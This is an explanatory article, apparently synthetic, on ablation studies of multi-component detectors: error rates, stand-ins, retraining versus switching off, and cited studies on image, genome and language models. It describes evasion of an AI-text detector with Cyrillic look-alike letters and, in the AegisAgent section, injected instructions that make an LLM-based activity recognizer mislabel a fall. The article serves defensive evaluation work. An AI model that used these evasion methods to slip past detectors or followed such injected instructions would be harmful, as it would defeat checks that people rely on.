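# Ablation studies of multi-component detectors: finding which part supplies the robustness

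## What an ablation study of a detector is meant to show

Machine learning researchers use ablation studies to find out what each part of a system contributes. They remove one part, measure how the rest performs and compare the result with the complete system. These studies are especially useful for detectors, which give each input a score and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Detectors exist for AI-written text, manipulated images, malware and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a web page or document so that an AI system will follow them). People try to get past detectors, and the builders respond by adding parts, such as a step that cleans the input, training data made from attacked examples, a second model or a rule that combines several scores. If the detector then holds up under attack, its overall performance doesn't show which part made the difference.

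Here, a component is any separable part of the detector or its training. The full system has every component. A variant omits one or more components or replaces them with something simpler.

### An example with four components

A hypothetical detector of AI-written text has four components. The first, input cleaning, converts unusual characters to ordinary ones and deletes invisible ones. A classifier, which is a language model trained on labelled human and AI texts, then scores the cleaned text between 0 and 1. Alongside the classifier, a feature branch measures sentence lengths and punctuation, uses a second language model to measure how predictable the words are, and turns these measurements into its own score. Finally, a combining rule takes a weighted average of the two scores. The builder fitted the weights on a small set of texts, some of which had altered characters.

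Suppose a student has a chatbot write a film review and then runs it through a tool that replaces some Latin letters with Cyrillic letters of the same shape. On screen nothing has changed. For a program, though, a word with a Cyrillic "а" in it is a different string of characters, one that hardly ever occurs in English. Input cleaning turns the letters back. The classifier gives the cleaned review 0.84, the feature branch gives it 0.60, and the combining rule, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, produces

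0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.768.

The threshold is 0.70, so the detector flags the review. Without the cleaning, the odd letters in the same review lower the classifier's score to 0.30 and the feature branch's to 0.55. The combined score is then 0.375, and the review passes as human. This is weak evidence that input cleaning supplies the robustness, because it comes from one text. Even a test on a thousand texts would need a fair way to count the hits and the mistakes.

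### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector can go wrong by missing an AI text or by flagging a human one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. Here is what the invented detector does with 1,000 AI texts and 1,000 human texts that nobody has tampered with:

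| Threshold | AI texts flagged | TPR | Human texts flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 970 | 97% | 80 | 8% |
| 0.70 | 910 | 91% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 620 | 62% | 1 | 0.1% |

Lowering a detector's threshold makes it catch more AI texts but also flag more human ones. A statement such as "the detector catches 97%" therefore means little without the false positive rate (FPR), and two detectors, or two variants of one detector, are comparable only at the same FPR. The usual measure is the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed FPR, which is the share of AI texts the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of human texts. The invented detector has a TPR of 91% at 1% FPR. Which FPR to fix depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A university that checks 20,000 honestly written essays at 1% FPR will falsely accuse about 200 students.

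Many papers report the AUROC instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it has a handy interpretation: it is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. For *m* AI texts with scores *a* and *n* human texts with scores *h*,

AUROC = (number of pairs with *a* > *h* + ½ × number of pairs with *a* = *h*) / (*m* × *n*).

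If three AI texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and three human texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the AI text has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it averages over thresholds that no one would use. A detector that scores 80% of AI texts above every human text and the other 20% below every human text has an AUROC of 0.80, and it catches 80% of AI texts at 1% FPR. A detector that scores 20% of human texts above every AI text and the other human texts below every AI text also has an AUROC of 0.80, but it catches no AI texts at 1% FPR, because the threshold has to sit above all of them. An ablation that reports only AUROC could therefore fail to show that a component matters a great deal at the threshold used in practice.

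### What robustness means

The table above describes texts of the kind the detector was built for, whereas robustness concerns other kinds of text. In *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, a survey of image models, Gupta and Passerone (2025) describe a robust network as one that generalises to unseen data and withstands transformations, noise, errors and adversarial attacks. They treat shifts in the data, noisy or distorted inputs and deliberate attacks as separate requirements. For a detector, robustness can be defined more narrowly as how well detection holds up on attacked inputs or on inputs unlike the training data.

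Those two halves need separate tests. In a deliberate attack, someone alters an input to lower the detector's score, as the student's letter-swapping tool does. Gupta and Passerone call an attack on a finished model an evasion attack, and one that tampers with the training data a poisoning attack. They also sort attackers by how much they know about the model, from full access to its internals to access only to its outputs. A change of domain or generator involves no adversary. A detector trained on news articles may have to judge lab reports, or a new chatbot may write in a different style, and detection may suffer in either case.

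A detection rate measured on a new chatbot's output can be trusted further than one measured under attack. A researcher can collect a few thousand texts from the new chatbot and estimate the detection rate about as well as for any other chatbot. Attacks have no such population to sample from, because the attacker reacts to the detector and picks whatever works. A detection rate under attack is therefore known only for the attacks the researcher tried, at the effort the researcher put in.

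### Where the method comes from

The word "ablation" comes from biology, where it means removing or destroying tissue to learn what the tissue does. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens (1794–1867) removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed what the animals could no longer do. Researchers have used the technique for over two hundred years, according to *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018), which applies it to neural networks.

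*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) credits the name "ablation testing" to Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, who borrowed it from biology in 1975. Newell was writing about speech understanding systems, which had many interacting sources of knowledge. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), he thought that the contribution of a single part is often unclear even in a deliberately engineered system, and that removing the part is a practical way to find out. Before deep learning, language researchers mostly ablated sets of input features. Raji and colleagues note that the same test works on subsets of the training data and on pieces of a model's architecture, as long as the removal does not disable the system altogether.

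By 2018, too many papers skipped ablation studies or did them badly. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) listed the failure to identify the sources of empirical gains among four bad habits of the field. Papers would propose many changes at once and report one improved score, which led readers to believe that all the changes were necessary when sometimes only one was responsible. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that peer review encouraged this, since reviewers prize technical novelty and a paper with several new parts looks like more work. Their main example came from language modelling, where Melis and colleagues had shown that a series of published improvements came from better tuning of training settings, not from the new architectures that the original papers credited. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a network design hardly modified since 1997,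 beat the newer ones.

Ablation tables have since become standard in machine learning papers, but they have not entirely solved the problem. Hütten and colleagues observe that researchers often run ablations after the fact to show that a new module brings some measurable benefit, rather than to learn how the system works. Lipton and Steinhardt themselves called ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and pointed to robustness checks and close study of errors as other ways to understand it.

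### Four questions that one table cannot settle at once

Part of the confusion comes from expecting one table to answer several questions. A reader who sees that detection fell by eight points without input cleaning may want to know whether the system needs the cleaning, whether cleaning would be enough without the other additions, how much of the improvement it accounts for, or whether it is worth including. The answers can differ, as they do for the invented detector, whose figures below are TPR at 1% FPR. The builder retrained each variant from scratch, which is a different test from switching off a component in a finished system.

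| Variant | Unattacked texts | Look-alike letters | New chatbot | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91% | 78% | 60% | 221 ms |
| Without input cleaning | 91% | 70% | 60% | 220 ms |
| Without feature branch | 86% | 74% | 66% | 41 ms |
| Classifier alone | 86% | 40% | 66% | 40 ms |

(Without the feature branch there is only one score, so the combining rule drops out too.)

Whether input cleaning is necessary depends on the detection target. If the operator wants to catch at least 65% of texts with look-alike letters, input cleaning is not necessary, because the system still catches 70% without it. The feature branch is not necessary for that target either. If the target is 75%, both are necessary. A component is always necessary for a particular system and standard, but papers that use the word "necessary" seldom state a standard.

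An ablation study can test whether a component is sufficient alone. Input cleaning produces no score, so the test is whether it is enough as the only addition to the bare classifier. With a target of 65%, cleaning is sufficient because it raises detection from 40% to 74%. The feature branch with its combining rule is also sufficient, at 70%. Neither component is necessary, since either one reaches the target without the other.

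Neuroscientists ran into the same difficulty. They long took lesions as the best evidence that a brain region is necessary for a function, and activity during a task as evidence that it is sufficient. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how they had to revise this view once they accepted degeneracy, the principle that different neural systems can produce the same behaviour. Some functions may have no region that is both necessary and sufficient. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* raises the question of whether a damaged region should still be called necessary if the symptom lasts only until the surviving circuits adapt. The invented detector recovered in a similar way. Switching off the cleaning immediately and sharply reduced detection of the student's review. When the builder retrained the system without the cleaning,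 most of the lost detection came back, because the combining rule shifted weight to the feature branch, whose sentence and punctuation counts do not depend on the letters.

The share of the gain that belongs to input cleaning depends on how it is measured. The full system catches 38 points more of the altered texts than the classifier alone. Removing cleaning from the full system lowers detection by 8 points, while adding it to the bare classifier raises detection by 34. For the feature branch and its rule, the figures are 4 and 30. The removal figures add up to 12 and the addition figures to 64, rather than 38, because the effect of each component depends on whether the other is present. Reporting only removals would therefore make both components look minor, while reporting only additions would greatly overstate their combined effect.

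Whether a component is worth keeping depends on who runs the detector as well as on the detector itself. Input cleaning takes a millisecond and adds 8 points against look-alike letters, though it also garbles honest essays that quote Russian. The feature branch takes 180 milliseconds and adds 4 points. A platform that screens ten million comments a day would probably drop the feature branch, but an examiner with a single disputed essay would hardly notice the delay.

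### Why ordinary accuracy is a poor guide

Input cleaning does more than the feature branch against look-alike letters. On unattacked texts, however, the cleaning makes no difference and the branch adds five points, so a builder who looked only at that column would keep the branch and remove the cleaning.

Researchers call the comparison in play here the leave-one-out effect. Write *S* for the score of a system on a test set *T*. The effect of component *c* is

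Δ(*c*, *T*) = *S*(full system, *T*) − *S*(full system without *c*, *T*).

Δ is defined for a particular test set, and its value on one set does not determine its value on another. For the feature branch, Δ is +5 on unattacked texts, +4 on texts with look-alike letters and −6 on texts from a new chatbot. For input cleaning it is 0, +8 and 0. Ordinary test texts usually come from the same sources as the training texts and share their quirks. If the old chatbot favoured sentences of even length, a branch that measures sentence length will raise the ordinary score but mislead the detector when a new chatbot writes less evenly. A defence such as input cleaning can help against an attack without raising the ordinary score, because it has nothing to correct in a text that nobody has tampered with.

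Real systems can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another, though the clearest example here comes from a different task. Hütten and colleagues studied DETR, an image model that names objects and draws boxes around them. They set randomly chosen weights in the trained model to zero, 100 times for each setting, without retraining it. Zeroing 30% of the weights in one block of the layers that connect the model's object slots to the image made the boxes less accurate for most blocks. It also improved the naming of objects by up to 1.3 percentage points. The experiment doesn't provide evidence about robustness, because no one was attacking the model. But it shows that the same component can help one score and hurt another, so a researcher interested in robustness has to measure it directly.

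### The basic procedure

An ablation study of a detector comes down to five steps.

1. Fix the full system and write down the question, with the target it implies. "Does the detector still catch 65% of texts with look-alike letters at 1% FPR without input cleaning?" is a question that an experiment can answer.
2. List the components and make one variant for each removal. Where the system cannot run without a part, put something simple in its place, for instance a plain average for the fitted combining rule.
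3. Train every variant from the start on the same data and with the same care as the full system, leaving out only the data or training steps that are themselves the component under study.
4. Set each variant's threshold again so that all of them have the same false positive rate. An old threshold can give a variant a different rate of false alarms, and the comparison then mixes two effects. Test every variant on unattacked inputs, on attacked ones and on inputs from new domains or generators, and keep the results apart.
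5. Subtract each variant's score from the full system's score. Repeat the training with several seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run, to see whether the difference is larger than the ordinary scatter between runs.

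## Choosing the components and removing them

The list of components should cover training as well as the parts that run when the detector scores an input. System diagrams usually show only the running parts, but some of the robustness may come from training. The training components include the training data, any augmentation (altered copies of training examples), any adversarial training (training on attacked examples) and the loss terms (the separate quantities that training is meant to reduce). The running parts may include input cleaning, feature branches, the members of an ensemble (several models that score the same input), filter stages that decide easy cases before they reach a slower model, and a combiner that turns several scores into one.

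Removal means something different for each kind.

| Component | What removal means | What can stand in its place | When it cannot simply go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input cleaning | Raw input goes straight to the next stage | Nothing, or only the conversion that the next stage needs | The next stage cannot read raw input |
| Added data or augmentation | Training runs without those examples | Nothing, or the same number of ordinary examples | They are the only examples of their class |
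| Adversarial training | Training uses unattacked examples only | The same number of unattacked or randomly altered examples | It can always go, but only through a new training run |
| Loss term | Its weight in training becomes zero | Nothing | It is the only term that depends on the labels |
| Feature branch | The combiner gets no score from it | A constant, or a branch of equal size that receives random numbers | It is the only source of a score |
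| Ensemble member | The other members decide | A copy of another member with a different seed | There is only one member |
| Filter stage | Every input goes on to the next stage | A filter that stops the same share of inputs at random | The next stage accepts only the filter's output format |
| Combiner | Several scores remain and there is no verdict | A plain average, the maximum or a majority vote | Whenever there are two or more scores |

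A component can be removed without a replacement when it outputs the same kind of data it takes in. Input cleaning turns text into text, so the classifier can run without it. The same applies within the neural network in *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026). Each block in its main design adds a correction to its input, so deleting a block passes that input on unchanged. The blocks in another design, the U-Net, replace their input with a transformed version. Deleting one would give the next layer a kind of input it never handled in training, and Tian's code raises an error on any attempt to do so.

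Adding a feature branch makes a detector larger, and a larger model may do better whatever the extra part computes. To test for this, researchers can replace the branch with a dummy of the same size that receives random numbers. If the dummy brings the same improvement, the gain can't be credited to the sentence and punctuation measurements. In an ensemble, replacing one member with a second copy of another shows whether the members help because they differ or just because there are several of them.

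It also helps to check that a removal has removed something. Some tokenizers, the programs that cut text into units for a language model, automatically convert certain unusual characters, so a variant "without input cleaning" may still clean part of its input. Tian describes a similar mistake in an earlier project. To break the link between labels and data, Tian shifted each sequence's labels along by some distance. But 74% of the sequences had the same label throughout, so the shift left them unchanged, and the control's close agreement with the real result was meaningless. For a detector, the check can be as simple as printing what the classifier receives for a dozen attacked texts.

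### Splitting a bundle

Many components are really several changes under one name. The invented detector's combining rule is an example. Because the builder fitted its weights partly on altered texts, replacing the rule with a plain average takes away both the fitted weights and the only attacked examples that the detector ever learned from. Suppose the builder separates them and measures TPR at 1% FPR on texts with look-alike letters:

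| Combining rule | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|
| Weights fitted on ordinary and altered texts (full system) | 78% |
| Weights fitted on ordinary texts only | 73% |
| Plain average | 72% |

When the rule for combining scores is fitted without altered texts, five of the six points it seemed to add disappear. A paper that credited "learned score fusion" would therefore misidentify the main source of the gain. Another builder might get the same benefit without a fitted rule by adding a few altered texts to another part of the training.

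Adversarial training also combines several changes, since it usually adds examples and training steps as well as attacks. Training a variant on the same number of extra unattacked examples separates the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its content. Training another on randomly altered examples shows whether the attacks had to be deliberate. The feature branch combines sentence length, punctuation and word predictability, and how finely to divide it depends on the claim. Removing the whole branch is enough to test whether it helps, but a claim that predictability is what resists attack requires a variant that removes only that measurement.

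Language models can draft a list of ablations, but they miss many. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model reads a machine learning paper up to the end of its method section and proposes ablations, which are compared with the 230 ablations reported in 83 papers. In the second, it reads a full conference submission and proposes missing ablations, which are compared with those the reviewers requested, for 350 submissions. Averaged over both tasks, the best system in the current version, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the expected ablations, and 33% of its proposals matched one. Ten doctoral students did better on a sample of the first task, with an F1 score, which balances those two shares, of 0.66 against 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

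These scores are approximate because language models did the marking, and they agreed only moderately with human markers (a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). A sensible proposal was also marked wrong if it wasn't in the original paper, although this seems to be uncommon. Of the 105 proposals that Abramovich and Chechik checked, seven were valuable and absent from the paper. Models were better at proposing to remove a part than to modify or replace one, and many of their modifications only changed a numerical setting. But 59% of the ablations in the papers were modifications, so someone planning a study from a model's draft will probably need to work hardest on choosing the stand-ins.

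### Switching off and retraining

A researcher can remove a component before or after training. Papers call both "ablation", but they are different procedures.

| Step | Switch-off ablation | Retrained ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Start from | The finished system | The recipe for training it |
| Remove | Disable the part and insert a stand-in if needed | Delete the part from the recipe or replace it there |
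| Let the rest adapt | No, all other weights stay as they are | Yes, everything else trains from the start |
| Set the threshold | Again, for the same FPR | Again, for the same FPR |
| Test | On the same test sets as the full system | On the same test sets as the full system |
| Typical cost | One round of testing | One training run per variant and seed, then testing |

In the invented detector, retraining without input cleaning lowered detection of texts with look-alike letters from 78% to 70%, a loss of 8 points. If switching off the cleaning in the finished detector lowered detection to 35%, the loss would be 43 points. Both figures would be correct. They differ because the combining rule can shift weight to the feature branch only if it is retrained.

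A claim about the source of robustness is usually a claim about design. When a paper says that input cleaning makes its detector robust, readers take it to mean that a similar detector without cleaning would be much less robust, and they may add cleaning to their own systems. Only retraining the detector without cleaning tests that claim. Switching cleaning off in the trained detector is useful to an operator who wants to know what happens if the cleaning module crashes, or if an attacker finds a character missing from its conversion table. In both cases, the rest of the detector will not have adapted to the failure.

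Training data, adversarial training and loss terms act only during training, so removing them requires retraining. For other components, an option between disabling the component and retraining the whole system is to keep the trained models and refit only the combiner. This takes little compute and would recover much of the loss in the invented detector, but it shows only what the builder could achieve without cleaning while keeping the old classifier. A paper should state which parts were retrained, because "ablation" can refer to any of these methods.

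### An eightfold disagreement

Tian measured how much the two methods can differ. The networks in the study label sequences rather than detect attacks. They read 4,096 positions, such as sites along a chromosome, and label each one, for example with the population it descends from. The convolutions (the layers that combine neighbouring positions) draw on 9 positions for each label when the network has only its first block, and on 2,049 when it has all nine blocks.

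Tian estimated how much accuracy the eight long-range blocks contribute both by deleting them from the trained network and by training a one-block network from scratch. On simulated genomes, averaged over five levels of difficulty, deletion lowered accuracy by 0.3511, or about 35 percentage points, while retraining without the blocks lowered it by 0.0423. The deletion estimate was thus 8.3 times the retraining estimate. On sequences spliced together from real human chromosomes, the drops were 0.2919 and 0.0181, a factor of 16.1.

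The cause was a second route for information, through the normalisation layers. These layers rescale numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. In these networks the mean and spread were calculated over the whole sequence, so each position received a faint summary of all the others. Labels in these tasks seldom switch within a sequence, and often never do, so a rough summary is nearly enough to label every position. Each block has its own normalisation layers, so deleting eight blocks removed 16 of the network's 19, and most of the second route with them. The three remaining layers could still have supplied the summary, but the remaining weights had been trained to use it in its old form. A one-block network trained from scratch learns to get the summary from the layers it has.

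Tian tested this explanation by changing the normalisation while keeping the task, data, seeds and the rest of the architecture fixed. The table shows the results at one difficulty level.

| Normalisation | Summary of the whole sequence at test time | Cost of switching off | Cost after retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.4249 | 0.3740 | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | No | 0.4371 | 0.3741 | 1.2 |
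| Batch (fixed values at test time) | No | 0.4662 | 0.3687 | 1.3 |
| Instance (along the sequence) | Yes | 0.4165 | 0.0424 | 9.8 |
| Group (along the sequence and across channels) | Yes | 0.4099 | 0.0452 | 9.1 |

The two methods gave nearly the same results where there was no shared route to cut. The switch-off column alone would have hidden all of this, because its five values are close together even though the network needs some of the blocks and can do almost entirely without others.

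Switching off components also produced a false trend. Tian removed only the blocks with the longest reach and measured how much of the accuracy above chance remained. When the blocks were switched off without retraining, the remaining share fell from 0.79 on the easiest task to 0.28 on the hardest, as if harder tasks depended more on long-range blocks. With retraining, it fell only from 0.97 to 0.90. Switching off part of a detector and testing it against increasingly strong attacks could produce the same false trend. The part may seem to matter more under strong attack simply because a damaged detector performs badly on hard inputs.

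The exact ratios shouldn't be applied to detectors. Tian used three seeds for every measurement, and the real data came from one chromosome and one pair of populations. The effect also shrank as labels switched more often. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, usually normalise each position separately, so a text detector built on one is unlikely to have this particular problem. The more general problem is that removing a component can also remove something it shares with the rest of the system. Tian doesn't rank retraining above switching off in general, and considers switching off the right test where removing a component removes nothing else.

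### Other reasons why the two disagree

Switching a component off can also make it look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the predicted word's score, then replaced that layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts and measured how far the score fell.

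Removing a layer from the middle of the network lowered the score much less than the layer's direct contribution implied. When an attention layer (a layer that moves information between words) was removed, a later attention layer contributed more, and some late layers that normally lower the leading word's score lowered it less. Together these changes restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that added 10 points would lower the score by only about 3. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training, so training with missing parts doesn't explain the effect.

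This experiment tested recall of facts, and detectors may behave differently. Still, it shows that a small effect from switching a part off is weak evidence that the part does little. Switching off overestimated the effect in Tian's networks and underestimated it here, so no standard correction will convert a switch-off result into a retraining result.

The stand-in matters as well. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which can make the rest of the model treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that never arose in training. Only deletion says anything about the component. To keep spoofing small, Li and Janson choose the constant that disturbs the model least:

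*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*M* with the component set to *a*, *M* intact),

where *M* is the model and *L* measures how far apart the two outputs are. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average damage cannot be lower than that of the best constant.

They compared the best constant with the usual replacements for a component's output in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences where the model must work out who received an object. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the component's average output, and 17.7% as much as its output on a random other sentence. Compared with using the best constant, setting the component to zero overstated its importance about ninefold.

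The invented detector combines its scores as 0.7 × classifier + 0.3 × feature branch, with a threshold of 0.70. Switching off the branch by setting its score to 0 treats every text as entirely human. The combined score can then never exceed 0.70, so the detector flags nothing, and detection appears to fall from 91% to 0%. Resetting the threshold for 1% FPR fixes this, because in a weighted average any constant shifts all the scores equally. A new threshold would not help if the rule took the lower of the two scores, since a stand-in of 0 would give every text a score of 0 and no threshold could separate them. That rule needs a stand-in of 1, so that it returns the classifier's score, as it should when the branch is removed.

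Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much a model's score after a removal can depend on whether it was trained with the replacement. They removed parts of the input instead of parts of the model, replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour. An image classifier that scored 76.68% on intact photographs scored 0.5% on the altered ones. When the same architecture was retrained on photographs altered the same way, it scored 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the altered images being unfamiliar to the first model rather than from the lost pixels. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a replacement value is uninformative to a model only if the model has learned in training to treat it as uninformative.

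Retraining can also change which inputs appear to matter. Hooker and colleagues ran a small artificial test in which 4 of 16 inputs carried information about the label. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. Accuracy probably fell because all 16 inputs shared some noise, and the trained model was using the uninformative inputs to cancel it. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative inputs were gone. In tests on real photographs with retraining, several popular methods for finding the pixels that matter to a classifier did no better than picking pixels at random.

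Retraining has weaknesses too. Hooker and colleagues warn that if several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Components that can replace each other cause the same problem. A later critique, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), reports that scores from this procedure have a persistent "blurriness bias" when researchers use them to compare methods of finding important pixels. That criticism concerns the ranking of such methods, not ablations of whole components, but it is a reason not to assume that retraining makes a score neutral.

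### When detection collapses

If switching off a component has a very large effect, that component may provide most of the robustness, or its removal may have stopped the rest of the system from working. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AegisAgent*, report a result that could have either explanation. AegisAgent protects systems that use a language model to recognise what a person is doing, such as walking or falling, from wearable motion sensor data. An attacker might insert an instruction that makes a fall look like a walk. AegisAgent has three modules. A sanitizer repairs odd wording and abnormal sensor values, a verifier checks that the text fits the sensor data, and a reasoner queries the language model along several lines of reasoning and combines the answers.

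Wang and colleagues disabled each module and tested what was left on five activity recognition systems and fifteen kinds of attack.

| Version | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | about 85% |
| Without sanitizer | 53–57% |
| Without verifier | 46–49% |
| Without reasoner | 7–8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoner is essential. But the three losses, roughly 30, 37 and 77 points, add up to far more than the full system's 85%, so they can't be shares of its performance. The parts clearly depend on one another, and the meaning of the last row depends on which parts were still running without the reasoner. The paper doesn't list those parts.

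The paper's description of the design gives reason for doubt. The sanitizer and the verifier do most of their work by calling cleaning and checking functions in a shared store, the Memory Hub. A planning agent then decides whether an input is suspicious, and an executor agent carries out the defence. The paper groups the hub and these two agents with the reasoner in both its overview of the modules and its table of running times. If disabling the reasoner disabled that whole group, the sanitizer and the verifier had no functions to call and no part was left to flag an attack. The detection rate would then be close to zero whether or not careful reasoning helps.

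The other possibility is that the ablation removed only the extra reasoning and everything else kept running. Two working modules and the planning agent should then still have caught some attacks, so it is hard to explain why detection almost vanished. According to the table of running times, the reasoner was also active in only 20% of queries, though attacks may trigger it more often than harmless inputs do. A broken pipeline therefore seems more likely, but the published details don't settle it. The 7–8% figure is also ambiguous. If the test set contained only attacks, the variant missed nearly all of them. If half the inputs were harmless, the figure would be far worse than guessing, which would itself point to a fault.

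AegisAgent needs no training, so retraining cannot resolve the question, but a better stand-in for the reasoner could. Wang and colleagues could keep the hub and both agents and replace the reasoner with one plain query to the same language model. They could then check that the sanitizer still repairs a misspelt prompt and the verifier still flags a mismatched one, and run harmless inputs to count false alarms. They could also adjust the system's fixed cut-offs for each variant, such as the similarity score of 0.75 below which it cleans a prompt more strictly, because they chose those values for the full system. If detection still fell to 7–8%, they could attribute the drop to the loss of the reasoner.

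## Keeping everything else equal

A variant's score shows what the missing component did only if nothing else changed when it was removed. But removing a component can also change the amount of training data, the length of training, how well the settings suit the model, and the rate of false alarms. Any of these can affect detection as much as the component does.

### When the component is itself data

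For input cleaning, "retrained on the same data" means that the variant trains on the same texts as the full system, split into the same training, validation (for choosing settings) and test sets. The builder should still count the rows, since a later step that removes duplicates may delete more texts from one variant than from another. Adversarial training is harder to handle because the component is part of the data, so a variant without it can't train on the same texts.

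Suppose the builder of the invented detector adds adversarial training. Until now the classifier has learned from 100,000 unattacked texts. The builder adds 50,000 texts with look-alike letters that the input cleaning fails to convert. Both sets are half human and half AI. Training goes through all the texts three times and adjusts the model after every 50 texts, so the larger set takes 9,000 steps instead of 6,000. TPR at 1% FPR on texts with look-alike letters rises from 78% to 84%. There are three ways to build a variant without the attacked texts:

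| Training of the classifier | Texts | Steps | Look-alike letters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the 50,000 attacked texts (full system) | 150,000 | 9,000 | 84% | |
| Drop the attacked texts | 100,000 | 6,000 | 78% | 6 points |
| Drop them but keep the number of steps | 100,000 | 9,000 | 79% | 5 points |
| Replace them with fresh unattacked texts | 150,000 | 9,000 | 81% | 3 points |

Dropping the attacked texts shows what the builder would lose by never making them, so it is the right control for deciding whether to make them. But the 6 points include the benefit of more texts and longer training. Keeping the number of training steps the same means going through the 100,000 texts four and a half times. This tests whether longer training on the old texts would have done as well, and here longer training accounts for only 1 point. Replacing the attacked texts with fresh ones matches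 both the amount of data and the length of training, so the remaining 3 points come from the attacks. A paper that credits its detector's robustness to training on attacks should report those 3 points, because any 50,000 extra texts would have added the other 3.

The replacement control also takes the most work. A program can alter 50,000 texts in minutes, but someone has to collect fresh human ones. They should come from the same sources as the old texts, or the variant gains variety that the full system never had. A builder who can't get them can still run the equal-steps variant, but has to report that the result mixes the effect of the amount of data with the effect of its content. The balance of classes matters too. If the builder had altered only AI texts, the full training set would have been two-thirds AI, and dropping the altered texts would have changed that share to half.

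### How long to train

Training every variant for the same number of steps is not always fair either, because one may be at its best early in training and another late. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed how much this could distort comparisons between defences. They studied image classifiers trained on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the pixels slightly over several steps to make the classifier fail. Researchers had published refinements to this training, including TRADES, which balances accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy on attacked ones. TRADES had a reported error of 43.4% on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

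Rice and colleagues trained a classifier with the older, plain method and measured its error on attacked test images throughout. The error fell to 43.2% soon after a scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model), then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, a pattern they called robust overfitting. With the same network design and 20-step attack as the TRADES paper, the best saved version of the plain classifier had an error of 42.3%, slightly better than the published TRADES result. TRADES also needed early stopping, since its error in their own run rose from 44.1% at the best point to 50.6% at the end. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage had come from comparing a method that stopped early with one that didn't.

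One weakness of the experiment is that they picked the best version using the test set, which can make a result look better than it is. They checked this on a smaller network by holding out 1,000 training images and stopping where the error on those was lowest. The test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the version picked on the test set, so the shortcut made little difference. Of the several common remedies for overfitting they also tried, only extra training data clearly improved on early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier lowered the error to 40.2%.

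An ablation should use the same stopping rule for every variant but let the stopping point vary. Each variant can train for up to the same number of steps, and the builder keeps the checkpoint from each that does best on attacked validation examples.

### Settings and tuning budgets

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) investigated why the plain method had done so well. They listed the training settings of 21 published defences. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and training lengths from 30 to 300 passes through the data. Weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, took three different values. Few readers would have noticed these differences, because papers tend to compare network designs and give such settings only in the code.

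Changing weight decay alone had a large effect, as the table shows for one network on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a stronger test that combines four attacks.

| Weight decay | Correct, unattacked | Correct, 10-step PGD | Correct, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Changing weight decay raised accuracy under the PGD attack by 7 points but hardly affected accuracy on unattacked images. Tuning it on unattacked images alone would have given almost no reason to prefer the most robust value, so the score used to choose settings has to include attacked validation examples.

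These results also qualify the earlier finding about early stopping. Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005, while the original TRADES code used 0.0002, and Pang and colleagues credit part of the plain method's strong result to its better settings. Raising TRADES's weight decay improved its accuracy under AutoAttack by 2 to 4 points, depending on the network and other details. With 0.0005 for both methods and the same network, TRADES reached 53.8% and the plain method about 52%. This lead of under two points is weak evidence because the tables don't include the variation between runs, but it suggests that the plain method with early stopping had not quite matched the best TRADES could achieve.

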